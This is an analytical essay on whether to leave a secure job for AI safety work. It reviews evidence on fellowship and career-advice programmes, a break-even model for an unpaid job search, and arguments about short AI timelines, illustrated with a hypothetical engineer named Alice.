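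He is right that a near-miss study could not show whether MATS lowers existential risk. It could show whether MATS changes what people do, but a theory of change would have to explain how those changes affect the risk. But if job placements are too misleading to study, a recruitment post shouldn't cite them either.

Another commenter thought programmes should stop worrying about whether they work, choose a short-term target and keep improving on it. But if the imaginary fellowship's target were the share of fellows who find jobs, the easiest way to raise it would be to admit more people who were going to find jobs anyway.

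The commenter who proposed the lottery also distrusted studies of past applicants, because a programme could analyse its data privately and share it only if it liked the results. Publishing an analysis plan in advance does not fully prevent this, since the programme may already have seen the results. It would help if several programmes agreed to take part before any of them compared applicants' scores with their later careers.

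### When a few fellows matter most

Someone from ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, raised a different problem with comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff, which is that the comparison leaves out the strongest participants. In that person's experience, the fifteenth-best applicant is about as good as the sixteenth, but the bootcamp exists mainly for the top three, who often have more impact than the other twelve participants together.

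When another reader asked about impact that depends on a few people, the reviewer answered that the top applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the biggest difference to people near the cutoff. Neither had data, and an estimate based on people near the cutoff could be too low or too high. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the top three participants would do 100 units of good in a career without the bootcamp, and each of the other twelve would do 10. If the bootcamp raises the output of the top three by 5 percent and that of the others by 10 percent, it adds 15 units through the top three and 12 through the others, or 27 in total. Multiplying the gain near the cutoff, 1 unit per person, by fifteen gives only 15. But if the top three gain nothing, the true total is 12 and the same calculation overstates it.

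This is mainly a problem for funders deciding whether a programme should exist. Alice does not know whether she will get in, so she is more likely to be near the cutoff than in the top three. She should therefore want to know the programme's effect on people near the cutoff.

ML4Good has unusually good records for such a study. Each bootcamp gets 130 to 150 applications, interviews about 40 people and accepts around 20. With about 12 bootcamps a year, roughly 240 people a year are interviewed but not accepted. But a bootcamp may change careers less than a three-month fellowship does, and detecting a rise from 30 to 35 percent would take about 1,400 people in each group.

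The review prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment that it had written for a funding application and kept private. The assessment gives the survey's response rate, estimates results for people who did not reply, and states the full cost of each outcome. ML4Good chose its measures before it surveyed alumni, but not before it ran the bootcamps. It had no comparison group but said it would aim for one with its next cohort. Coefficient Giving has said it is considering a project to set clearer standards for how its grantees track their outcomes.

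### Two randomised trials of career advice

Animal Advocacy Careers (2021) ran two randomised trials of career help, though for careers in animal advocacy rather than in reducing existential risk. One tested an advising call of about an hour, similar to those that 80,000 Hours gives. The other tested an online course of about nine weeks, which covered effective altruism, animal advocacy and how to choose a career with impact, and ended with help in writing a career plan. The organisation registered both trials publicly in advance.

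| | Advising call | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Offered the service | 68 | 161 |
| Control group | 66 | 160 |
| Took part | 62 had a call | 120 did at least a tenth of the course |
| Completed it | 62 | 42 |

People in the control groups got an email apologising that the service was not available to them. Six months after they applied, Animal Advocacy Careers asked everyone about their attitudes, career plans, actions and expected impact. It compared everyone it had offered a service, including those who did not use it, with the control groups. This matters especially for the course, because the 42 people who finished it were probably more determined than the rest from the start.

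The share of people who said they had found a new role in which they could help animals was about 10 percentage points higher in the call group than in its control group. The difference was similar for people who said they had substantially changed how much they donated or volunteered, and about 20 points for those who had changed which nonprofits they supported. The course seemed to affect plans more than actions. The share of people reporting a substantial change to their long-term career plans was about 10 points higher, or about 20 if small changes count. Neither service seemed to change attitudes much. Animal Advocacy Careers had predicted better results but still found these impressive, if the services caused them.

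That condition is serious, because when the research organisation Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with different methods, it found effects of similar size but none was statistically significant. This is unsurprising for the call trial, which was small. Even if everyone had answered, a difference between 10 and 20 percent in groups of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

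Many people did not answer, and more dropped out of the control groups than out of the treatment groups. David Reinstein, who had given feedback on the study, pointed out that the people who remained in the two groups also differed in traits they had before the trial. Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but they won't stay similar if different sorts of people stop answering in each group.

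Advice that has no effect can appear to help if the people who succeed after getting it are especially likely to reply to a survey. In an invented example, 30 people find a new role in each of two groups of 100. In the control group, half of those who found a role and half of those who didn't reply, so 15 of the 50 replies report a new role, or 30 percent. In the group that got advice, 27 of the 30 successful people reply, because they are grateful or want to share good news, along with 43 of the other 70. Now 27 of 70 replies report a new role, or 39 percent. Judging by the replies, the advice helped about one person in ten, but the same number of people found new roles in both groups.

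Animal Advocacy Careers also checked people's jobs on LinkedIn between 7.5 and 13 months after they applied, which avoids this problem. It found the results promising but said the method was subjective and the period was probably too short for most people to have carried out their plans. Reinstein urged it to follow people for longer and to have the jobs rated by somebody who did not know which group each person was in. He thought the organisation should have been even more tentative, particularly in comparing the two services, since different people had applied to each.

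The comparison of staff time is more certain. The calls took about 3.5 times as much staff time per applicant as the course. Each extra call took about two hours, while adding a student to the course took almost no time. Animal Advocacy Careers guessed that the course was slightly more cost-effective, but its estimates were so uncertain that it put little weight on the exact figures.

By 2022, Animal Advocacy Careers had gone back to asking people, and estimated the effect of its course from interviews with participants who had found jobs in the field (Animal Advocacy Careers, 2022). After adjusting for the importance of each job and what would have happened without the course, it credited the course with the equivalent of placing five top candidates who would not otherwise have appeared. Interviews are cheaper than a trial and can explain how a course helped, but they again require guessing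 what participants would have done without it.

The trials offer only slight evidence that advice would help someone get work on existential risk. The services were less intensive than a fellowship, the jobs were in another field, and six months is a short time in a career. The trials do show that a small nonprofit can randomise hundreds of applicants and publish the results, including a reanalysis that weakened its own conclusions. An advising organisation with more applicants than advisers could allocate some of its calls by lottery and check applicants' LinkedIn profiles two years later.

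A free call would take Alice an hour, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. Resigning would cost her most of her savings and so calls for stronger evidence, but no trial has randomly assigned people to leave a job for AI safety or stay where they were.

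## Deciding with both kinds of evidence

Alice has to choose before anyone runs the studies that would help her most, but she can use each kind of evidence for the questions it suits. She can estimate what a year in the new job would be worth only by using a theory of change. Other people's careers are a better guide to whether she would get the job, keep it and live well in it.

MacKinlay's *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* combines both kinds of evidence in one calculation. It concerns someone who leaves a secure job to look for work in AI safety, knowing the search may well fail.

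### When a search that will probably fail is worth it

Let p be the chance that any one application succeeds. The model needs four other numbers:

- r, the number of applications Alice sends in a year
- U, how much better a year in the new job would be than a year in her present one, counting her pay, her donations and the good her work does, all in dollars
- c, what a year of searching costs her
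- d, the discount rate, which sets how quickly future gains lose value

With a discount rate of d, a gain that arrives t years from now keeps e^(−dt) of its value, so a gain of U every year from now on is worth U/d. MacKinlay links d to how long Alice expects her work to matter. A horizon of about three years gives d = 1/3, which makes success worth 3U.

Now take a short stretch of searching that lasts a fraction s of a year. Alice sends rs applications, so her chance of success is about rps and her expected gain is rps × U/d. The stretch costs her cs. The search is worth continuing if the gain exceeds the cost, and s cancels from both sides. Setting the two equal gives the break-even chance per application:

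p = cd/(rU)

For illustration, let c be 60 and U be 80, both in thousands of dollars a year, with 24 applications a year and d = 1/3. Then p is 20/1,920, or about 1 percent. She would average 0.25 successes a year, so her chance of at least one in six months would be 1 − e^(−0.125), or about 12 percent.

A search that fails 88 percent of the time therefore breaks even. Success is worth $240,000, so a 12 percent chance of it is worth about $28,000. The search also costs about $28,000 on average, slightly less than half of $60,000 because a successful search ends early.

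The amount Alice has saved does not appear in the formula. If her savings last L years, the expected value of the search is (rpU/d − c) × (1 − e^(−(rp+d)L))/(rp + d). The second factor is always positive, so the amount she has saved changes the size of this value but not whether it is positive. With twelve months of savings, she would still break even at 1 percent per application, but her chance of finding a job before the money ran out would rise to 22 percent.

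### What the model assumes

In the model, a gain of $28,000 cancels a loss of $28,000, which few people living on savings would accept. The model leaves out job satisfaction, though Alice could add a figure for it to U. It also assumes that job openings arrive at random at a steady average rate, and that her old job will still be there if she fails, which MacKinlay admits is optimistic. If she needed three extra months to find another software job, the break-even chance would rise to about 1.5 percent.

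The calculation also assumes that the gain lasts. Suppose engineers who make this move leave after two years on average, at a constant rate of 1/2 per year. That rate adds to the discount rate on the gain, so success is worth $80,000/(1/3 + 1/2), or $96,000 instead of $240,000. The break-even chance rises to 2.6 percent per application, or 27 percent over six months. Evidence about outcomes can therefore change the answer even if it doesn't affect the estimate of what a year of the work is worth. In Clearer Thinking's survey, 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving.

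Another problem is the assumption that applications are independent. Barnes, who has managed the 80,000 Hours job board, says that applicants often have great credentials but don't fit roles that require a lot of background knowledge and a particular set of skills. Someone rejected for lacking that knowledge may be rejected by the next employer for the same reason. If applications were independent, Alice would have no reason to give up after 50 rejections, since the next application would be as likely to succeed as the first.

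Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that she is the kind of candidate these employers want, and that each application has a 10 percent chance of success if she is and no chance otherwise. Her first application then has a 5 percent chance. Each rejection makes it more likely that she is the wrong kind of candidate, and after 21 in a row, the chance for her next application is just below the 1 percent she needs. At 24 applications a year, she would run out of savings long before her 21st rejection.

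### The most uncertain number

If U is 40 instead of 80, the break-even chance doubles to 2.1 percent, and Alice needs a 22 percent chance of success in six months. She can look up her salary and count her applications, but most of U comes from a theory of change.

In MacKinlay's example, the move costs Alice $78,000 a year in lower pay and lost donations. For U to be 80, her safety work must be worth $158,000 a year more than the work of whoever would otherwise have the job. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a forum post with a calculator, assumes that 30 percent of a worker's contribution would not have been made by anyone else. The post calls this figure a judgement call and reports finding no measurements. If $158,000 is instead the full value of Alice's work, a 30 percent share means she adds only about $47,000 a year. That is less than she gives up, so the search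 would not be justified even if it were certain to succeed. The share has to exceed 49 percent for any search to be worthwhile.

The same post argues that replacements are not always available. Its evidence is that applications to MATS are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers who end up in the field is growing only 1.25-fold. But the gap could also mean that there are too few jobs, in which case many good applicants are waiting to take Alice's place.

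Employers' descriptions of a job's importance are also hard to convert into U. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If Alice took that as the job's yearly value, one chance in 36,000 per application would be enough. But the money would exist without her, so she would add only the difference between her grants and the next candidate's. If hers were 1 percent better, she would add about $300,000 a year, which is still a lot, though the 1 percent is a guess.

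### Crowded fields and displaced applicants

Alice's contribution depends on how much better she is than the person she displaces, which depends on how talent is distributed. MacKinlay compares two cases. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the exponential, very good candidates exist but enormous outliers are rare. In a heavy-tailed one, such as the Fréchet, a few candidates are worth many times the average.

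The table shows this calculation for a single job, assuming that the employer can identify the best applicant and that the Fréchet distribution's shape parameter is 2. Everything is measured in multiples of what the average applicant would achieve.

| Talent | Applicants | Best applicant | Runner-up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed | 100 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Light-tailed | 1,000 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
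| Heavy-tailed | 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000 | 31.6 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

In the light-tailed case, the winner adds only as much as an average applicant would achieve, however many people apply, because a bigger pool produces a winner and a runner-up who are both better by the same amount. In the heavy-tailed case, the winner adds more as the pool grows, because winning against a thousand people is a sign of being exceptional.

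When several similar jobs are open, the runner-up for one may take another and displace whoever would have had it. The chain ends with someone who gets no safety job, and Alice should subtract that person's lost work from her own contribution. In MacKinlay's model, this person returns to ordinary work. If they start a useful project instead, Alice has displaced less than the model implies.

Before she applies, Alice doesn't know where she ranks, so she has to multiply the difference by her chance of winning. When the number of applicants rises from 100 to 1,000, an average applicant's expected contribution falls from 1 percent of a unit to 0.1 percent if talent is light-tailed, and from 5 percent to 1.6 percent if it is heavy-tailed. Crowding lowers the value of another attempt in both cases, but by a much smaller proportion when talent is heavy-tailed.

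The same reasoning gives a best number of applicants for the field. Suppose an average applicant would do $100,000 of good a year in the job, the benefit counts for three years, and each person who fails gives up $9,000 in donations during a six-month search. The best number of applicants for one job is then about 33 in the light-tailed case and about 278 in the heavy-tailed one. These numbers assume that applicants stop work to search. If they search in the evenings instead and each failure costs only $500 in donations, 600 applicants can be worthwhile even in the light-tailed case.

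MacKinlay also argues that in a heavy-tailed field, far too many people will try to enter, even if each of them correctly subtracts what the displaced person would have done. In one example, the best number of entrants is around 30,000, but more than 400,000 would enter. This happens because Alice finds another application worthwhile if its expected gain is at least about $690 a year, whereas her search costs the public $18,000 a year in donations.

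The comparison seems mistaken because it compares the cost of one application with the cost of a year. In MacKinlay's figures, Alice loses $25,000 and the public loses $9,000 over the same six months. Because her loss is larger, she will stop sooner than is best for the field if she cares only about impact and counts only what she would add. An excess of applicants is more likely to come from people crediting themselves with the whole value of the job. Such a person would count 5.2 units in the first row of the table, where the true figure is 1.

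Nobody has measured how unevenly achievement is distributed in AI safety. Academic citations suggest that achievement can be very uneven, but an employer has to recognise exceptional people before hiring them. MATS found that fine distinctions among its best applicants were largely guesswork. If employers chose entirely at random, the average hire would be no better with 1,000 applicants than with ten, even if a few applicants were far better than the rest.

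MacKinlay concludes that someone in Alice's position should probably donate unless talent is very heavy-tailed and she is one of the few exceptional candidates. That seems right for a long unpaid search, but less convincing as an argument against applying, since an application takes so little effort. MacKinlay wants employers to publish how many people pass each stage, broken down by seniority, and to tell rejected applicants roughly where they ranked. Being told "top quarter" or "bottom half" would help Alice more than most general advice about whether to enter the field.

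### Personal fit as a tie-breaker

Karnofsky advises people who want to make a difference to give high priority to personal fit. The advice works best once they have used a theory of change to shortlist roles that seem about equally promising. Karnofsky thinks there can now be many such roles. In an interview summarised by Wiblin, he says AI safety has many well-defined projects and can probably use whatever skills a person has.

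Under one set of assumptions, Alice's two testing jobs had a 3 percent and a 3.2 percent chance of causing a company to delay a dangerous release. She can't estimate these chances accurately enough for the difference to mean anything. But if she would stay four years with one team and two with the other, and be equally productive each year, she would achieve twice as much with the first. She can also learn more about her fit with each team, for example by working with them for a week, than about the last steps in her theory of change.

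Fit should count for less when the theories of change differ greatly. If one job seems 20 times as valuable as another for reasons that survive criticism, being twice as good at the second doesn't make up for it. Skill achieves nothing if the work is useless, and makes things worse if it's harmful. Alice could therefore first drop every job whose theory of change falls below a minimum standard, then ask which of the rest would suit her.

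People may take too narrow a view of which jobs would suit them. 80,000 Hours gives the examples of a professional writer on religion and medieval history who now writes about AI, and a critical care nurse who moved into an AI-related job. It suggests looking first for the AI safety version of one's current work, then for quite different jobs that need the same abilities. It also warns people, especially those under 30, against sticking with a skill just because it took years to learn.

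Some moves are much harder to reverse than Alice's. The same post says that academics at the start of their careers probably can't switch without weakening their chances of an academic job, whereas a tenured professor can write about AI and keep their job. Even if both have the same fit and theory of change, the early-career academic should want stronger evidence before moving.

### Small tests and rules for stopping

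Small tests are valuable in this model because they reduce the cost of a search by more than they reduce the chance of finding a job. If Alice keeps her job and applies in the evenings, her search might cost her the equivalent of $6,000 a year instead of $60,000, while her applications fall from 24 a year to 12. The break-even chance per application drops from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 480. If her true chance is 1 percent per application, six months of evening applications gives her a 6 percent chance of a job, half that of a full-time search, at a tenth of the cost.

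Tests can also show that she is wasting her time. In the earlier case, there is a 50 percent chance that no employer wants her. If none does, she will search for the full six months and waste $30,000. A reliable test beforehand would be worth about $15,000 to her, because it would have a 50 percent chance of saving her the $30,000. No real test is that reliable, but a blunt conversation with someone who hires engineers costs almost nothing.

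MacKinlay suggests applying for a career-transition grant and staying in one's job if a major funder refuses. A grant would lower Alice's costs, so she should apply. A refusal is weaker evidence against changing careers than MacKinlay's rule implies, because a funder may reject good candidates for lack of money or time. But a refusal would still be a reason to get a second opinion before resigning.

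On the SuperDataScience podcast, Benjamin Todd recommends having three plans. Plan A is a person's best guess at what to aim for, plan B covers nearby alternatives, and plan Z is what to do if everything goes wrong. Alice's plan A is the testing team, and her plan B might be the government team or computer security at an AI company. Her plan Z is to return to software engineering and resume her donations. For this to work, she needs to know how long finding another software job would take and keep enough savings to cover the search.

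She should decide in advance when to switch to plan Z, because a person who has just had a promising interview or a painful rejection will judge badly. The conditions should cover more than the job search:

| What she is watching | A condition she might set |
|---|---|
| Search | Stop after 20 rejections without a final interview |
| Money | Return to software work when two months' savings remain |
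| Theory of change | Leave the team if companies ignore three serious warnings in a row |
| Life | Leave if she has slept badly for two months and a change of duties has not helped |

These thresholds are invented, and other people would choose different ones. The first should depend on how many rejections came from employers who examined her work, since 20 automatic refusals may mean only that her CV is badly written. The third applies to a failure that she could otherwise explain away for years.

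Such rules also keep people from reconsidering all the time. In an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on career mistakes, Alex Lawsen's examples include constantly considering other options and over-optimising the choice. Alice could review her conditions every three months and otherwise get on with the work. If she discovers that her work is doing harm, though, she shouldn't wait for the next review to reconsider.

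### The call to switch for 2027

All this takes time, and 80,000 Hours has argued that there may be very little left. In its appeal of 30 November 2026, Rodriguez says that AI companies are close to handing over the development of AI to their own models, and that within 12 to 18 months there could be systems that surpass people in every way, don't do what people want, and can't be switched off. Rodriguez used to answer "maybe" when people asked whether they should move into AI safety, because many of them were already saving children's lives or reducing animal suffering, but no longer hedges. Rodriguez now says that readers who could do the work should make a plan that week and aim to have applied for several jobs before Christmas.

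In the appeal, Rodriguez also argues that the work can succeed. Bill Gates, Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon and the pope all want tighter limits on AI, and safety organisations have money but can't find enough of the right people. Rodriguez relies on Claire Zabel for advice on what to do. Zabel leads a team at Coefficient Giving that looks for projects that would help if transformative AI arrives soon. She thinks most people should influence AI companies, influence policy that can change quickly, or do safety research that produces useful results quickly. Testing models for dangerous abilities is one of Rodriguez's examples, so Alice's plan A fits this advice.

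Much of the appeal addresses people's reasons for hesitating. Those doing other important work can return to it later if humanity survives. Those who fear they know too little can take an online course and build something that shows what they can do. 80,000 Hours hired one staff member after he built a platform that matched people with AI safety jobs. Rodriguez admits that applicants may hear nothing back and take the silence as a judgment on themselves. Rodriguez also recalls that applying for effective altruism jobs led to some of the worst moments of their own twenties.

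For people who find the decision too big, Rodriguez passes on advice from Calum Best, who spent two years stuck before moving from global health to AI safety. Best suggests starting with one application, one conversation or one evening of reading.

The appeal gives no estimate of how many people who follow it will find work. The platform builder's success shows that a side project can lead to a job, but not how often. Barnes points out that organisations that want more people may still lack the managers to supervise them. Rodriguez tells readers who fail that they will at least know they tried. That may console Alice, but she would still have forgone donations during a full-time search.

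### What a short deadline changes

Zabel's argument for speed is that delay reduces the time left for useful work. If the useful period is a year and a switch takes three months, nine months of useful work remain. Waiting one month wastes a ninth of that, or 11 percent. The result depends heavily on how long the job search takes. If Alice needs eight months to get a job, as one applicant did, she has four months left and loses a quarter of them by waiting a month.

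In MacKinlay's model, a shorter horizon makes an unpaid search harder to justify because the reward for success doesn't last as long. If Alice's work will matter for about one year instead of three, d rises from 1/3 to 1. With everything else unchanged, the break-even chance triples to 3.1 percent per application, or 31 percent over six months.

But someone who accepts the appeal also thinks that a year of work in 2027 is worth more than a year of work later. If Alice's work is worth three times as much, its value rises from $158,000 to $474,000 a year, while her pay and donations stay the same. U is then 396, and the break-even chance falls to 0.6 percent. So a short deadline can be a reason either to resign or to stay, depending on how much more Alice thinks the work would achieve in 2027.

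Short timelines also make outcome evidence less useful. The people in MATS's 2024 survey looked for work when employers wanted different skills and AI models could do less of an engineer's job. Rodriguez warns employees of AI companies that their voice matters only until AI can do their jobs. If that happens within two years, Alice will learn little about her own prospects from records of how satisfied people were after five years in a role. Records of how people react to rejection, debt or moving away from friends should stay useful longer, because those reactions depend less on technology.

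A wrong theory of change also becomes more dangerous, because there is less time to notice the mistake. Segerie revised a strategy about a dozen times in four years. Somebody with one year left might manage two or three revisions, and a law or a widely used test could take longer than that to show any effect. The best response is probably to prefer work whose failures appear quickly. If Alice warns a company before each release, she can find out within weeks how the company responded, while a new method for making future AI safe might have no results to examine by the deadline.

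### Acting now or preparing longer

Opportunities can disappear while people prepare. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, Brundage argues that the opportunities lost in 2025 included timely, strong regulation. Industry lobbying weakened some laws, including California's SB 53, and pressure from the United States threatens enforcement of the European Union's AI Act. Rodriguez counts a Californian law on reporting risks as a win. Both think policy matters now, but a newcomer who wants to copy recent successes should know that people in the field disagree about which efforts succeeded.

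The best preparation depends on how much time there is. Delaney says in *What timelines to act on* that policy work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines, that US government policy work can matter on nearly all timelines, and that building skills and credentials suits medium or long ones. Someone who starts a master's degree is therefore assuming there will be time to use it.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether people should concentrate on the shortest timelines. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The 2027 world may have more risk left to reduce, and fewer people will have worked on reducing it. But Forethought roughly estimates that a world that avoids an AI takeover in 2035 is 30 to 50 percent better than one that avoids it in 2027, mainly because a small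 group is less likely to seize power. Cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

Forethought thinks it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once meet that condition. Donors probably do more good on medium timelines, because there is more time to turn money into useful projects. The available money and number of people also grow over time. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large after eight years.

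Alice is a donor now and would need some months to become a useful researcher, so she falls between the two groups. Forethought's argument supports a switch most clearly for people further along than she is, while Rodriguez's appeal is addressed to people who have not yet started. Forethought calls its note rough and says it is not very confident in its conclusions. Its comparison also leaves out how likely each world is, so Alice has to estimate that herself.

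She can do this by comparing switching now, which takes three months, with training for a year, which would make her 20 percent more productive afterwards. If only one year remains, switching gives nine months of useful work and training gives none. If ten years remain, switching gives 117 months and training gives the equivalent of about 130. If every month of work counts equally, she should switch now only if she thinks the one-year case is more than 58 percent likely. If a month of work counts three times as much in the one-year case, the threshold falls to 32 percent.

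These numbers leave out the danger of choosing badly in a hurry. Karnofsky thinks it is a mistake to rush into a mediocre fit, and would rather people stay out of AI jobs while they build skills and wait for a great one. He also warns against treating the period as a time to be a hero. But if there is only a year left, someone who waits for a great fit might never start. The advice to wait is easier to accept for jobs that could cause serious harm if done badly, such as writing tests that companies will rely on, than for jobs where a mediocre worker is merely less useful.

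Alice can act before she settles the date, because Rodriguez first asks for a few applications by Christmas. She can write those in the evenings while keeping her present job. People who can't change jobs can use a list of seven projects against AI risk, which 80,000 Hours published five days before the appeal. If a team makes Alice an offer in January, she can compare a particular job, manager and salary with staying where she is. If nobody does, she still has her six months of savings and some idea of why employers turned her down.
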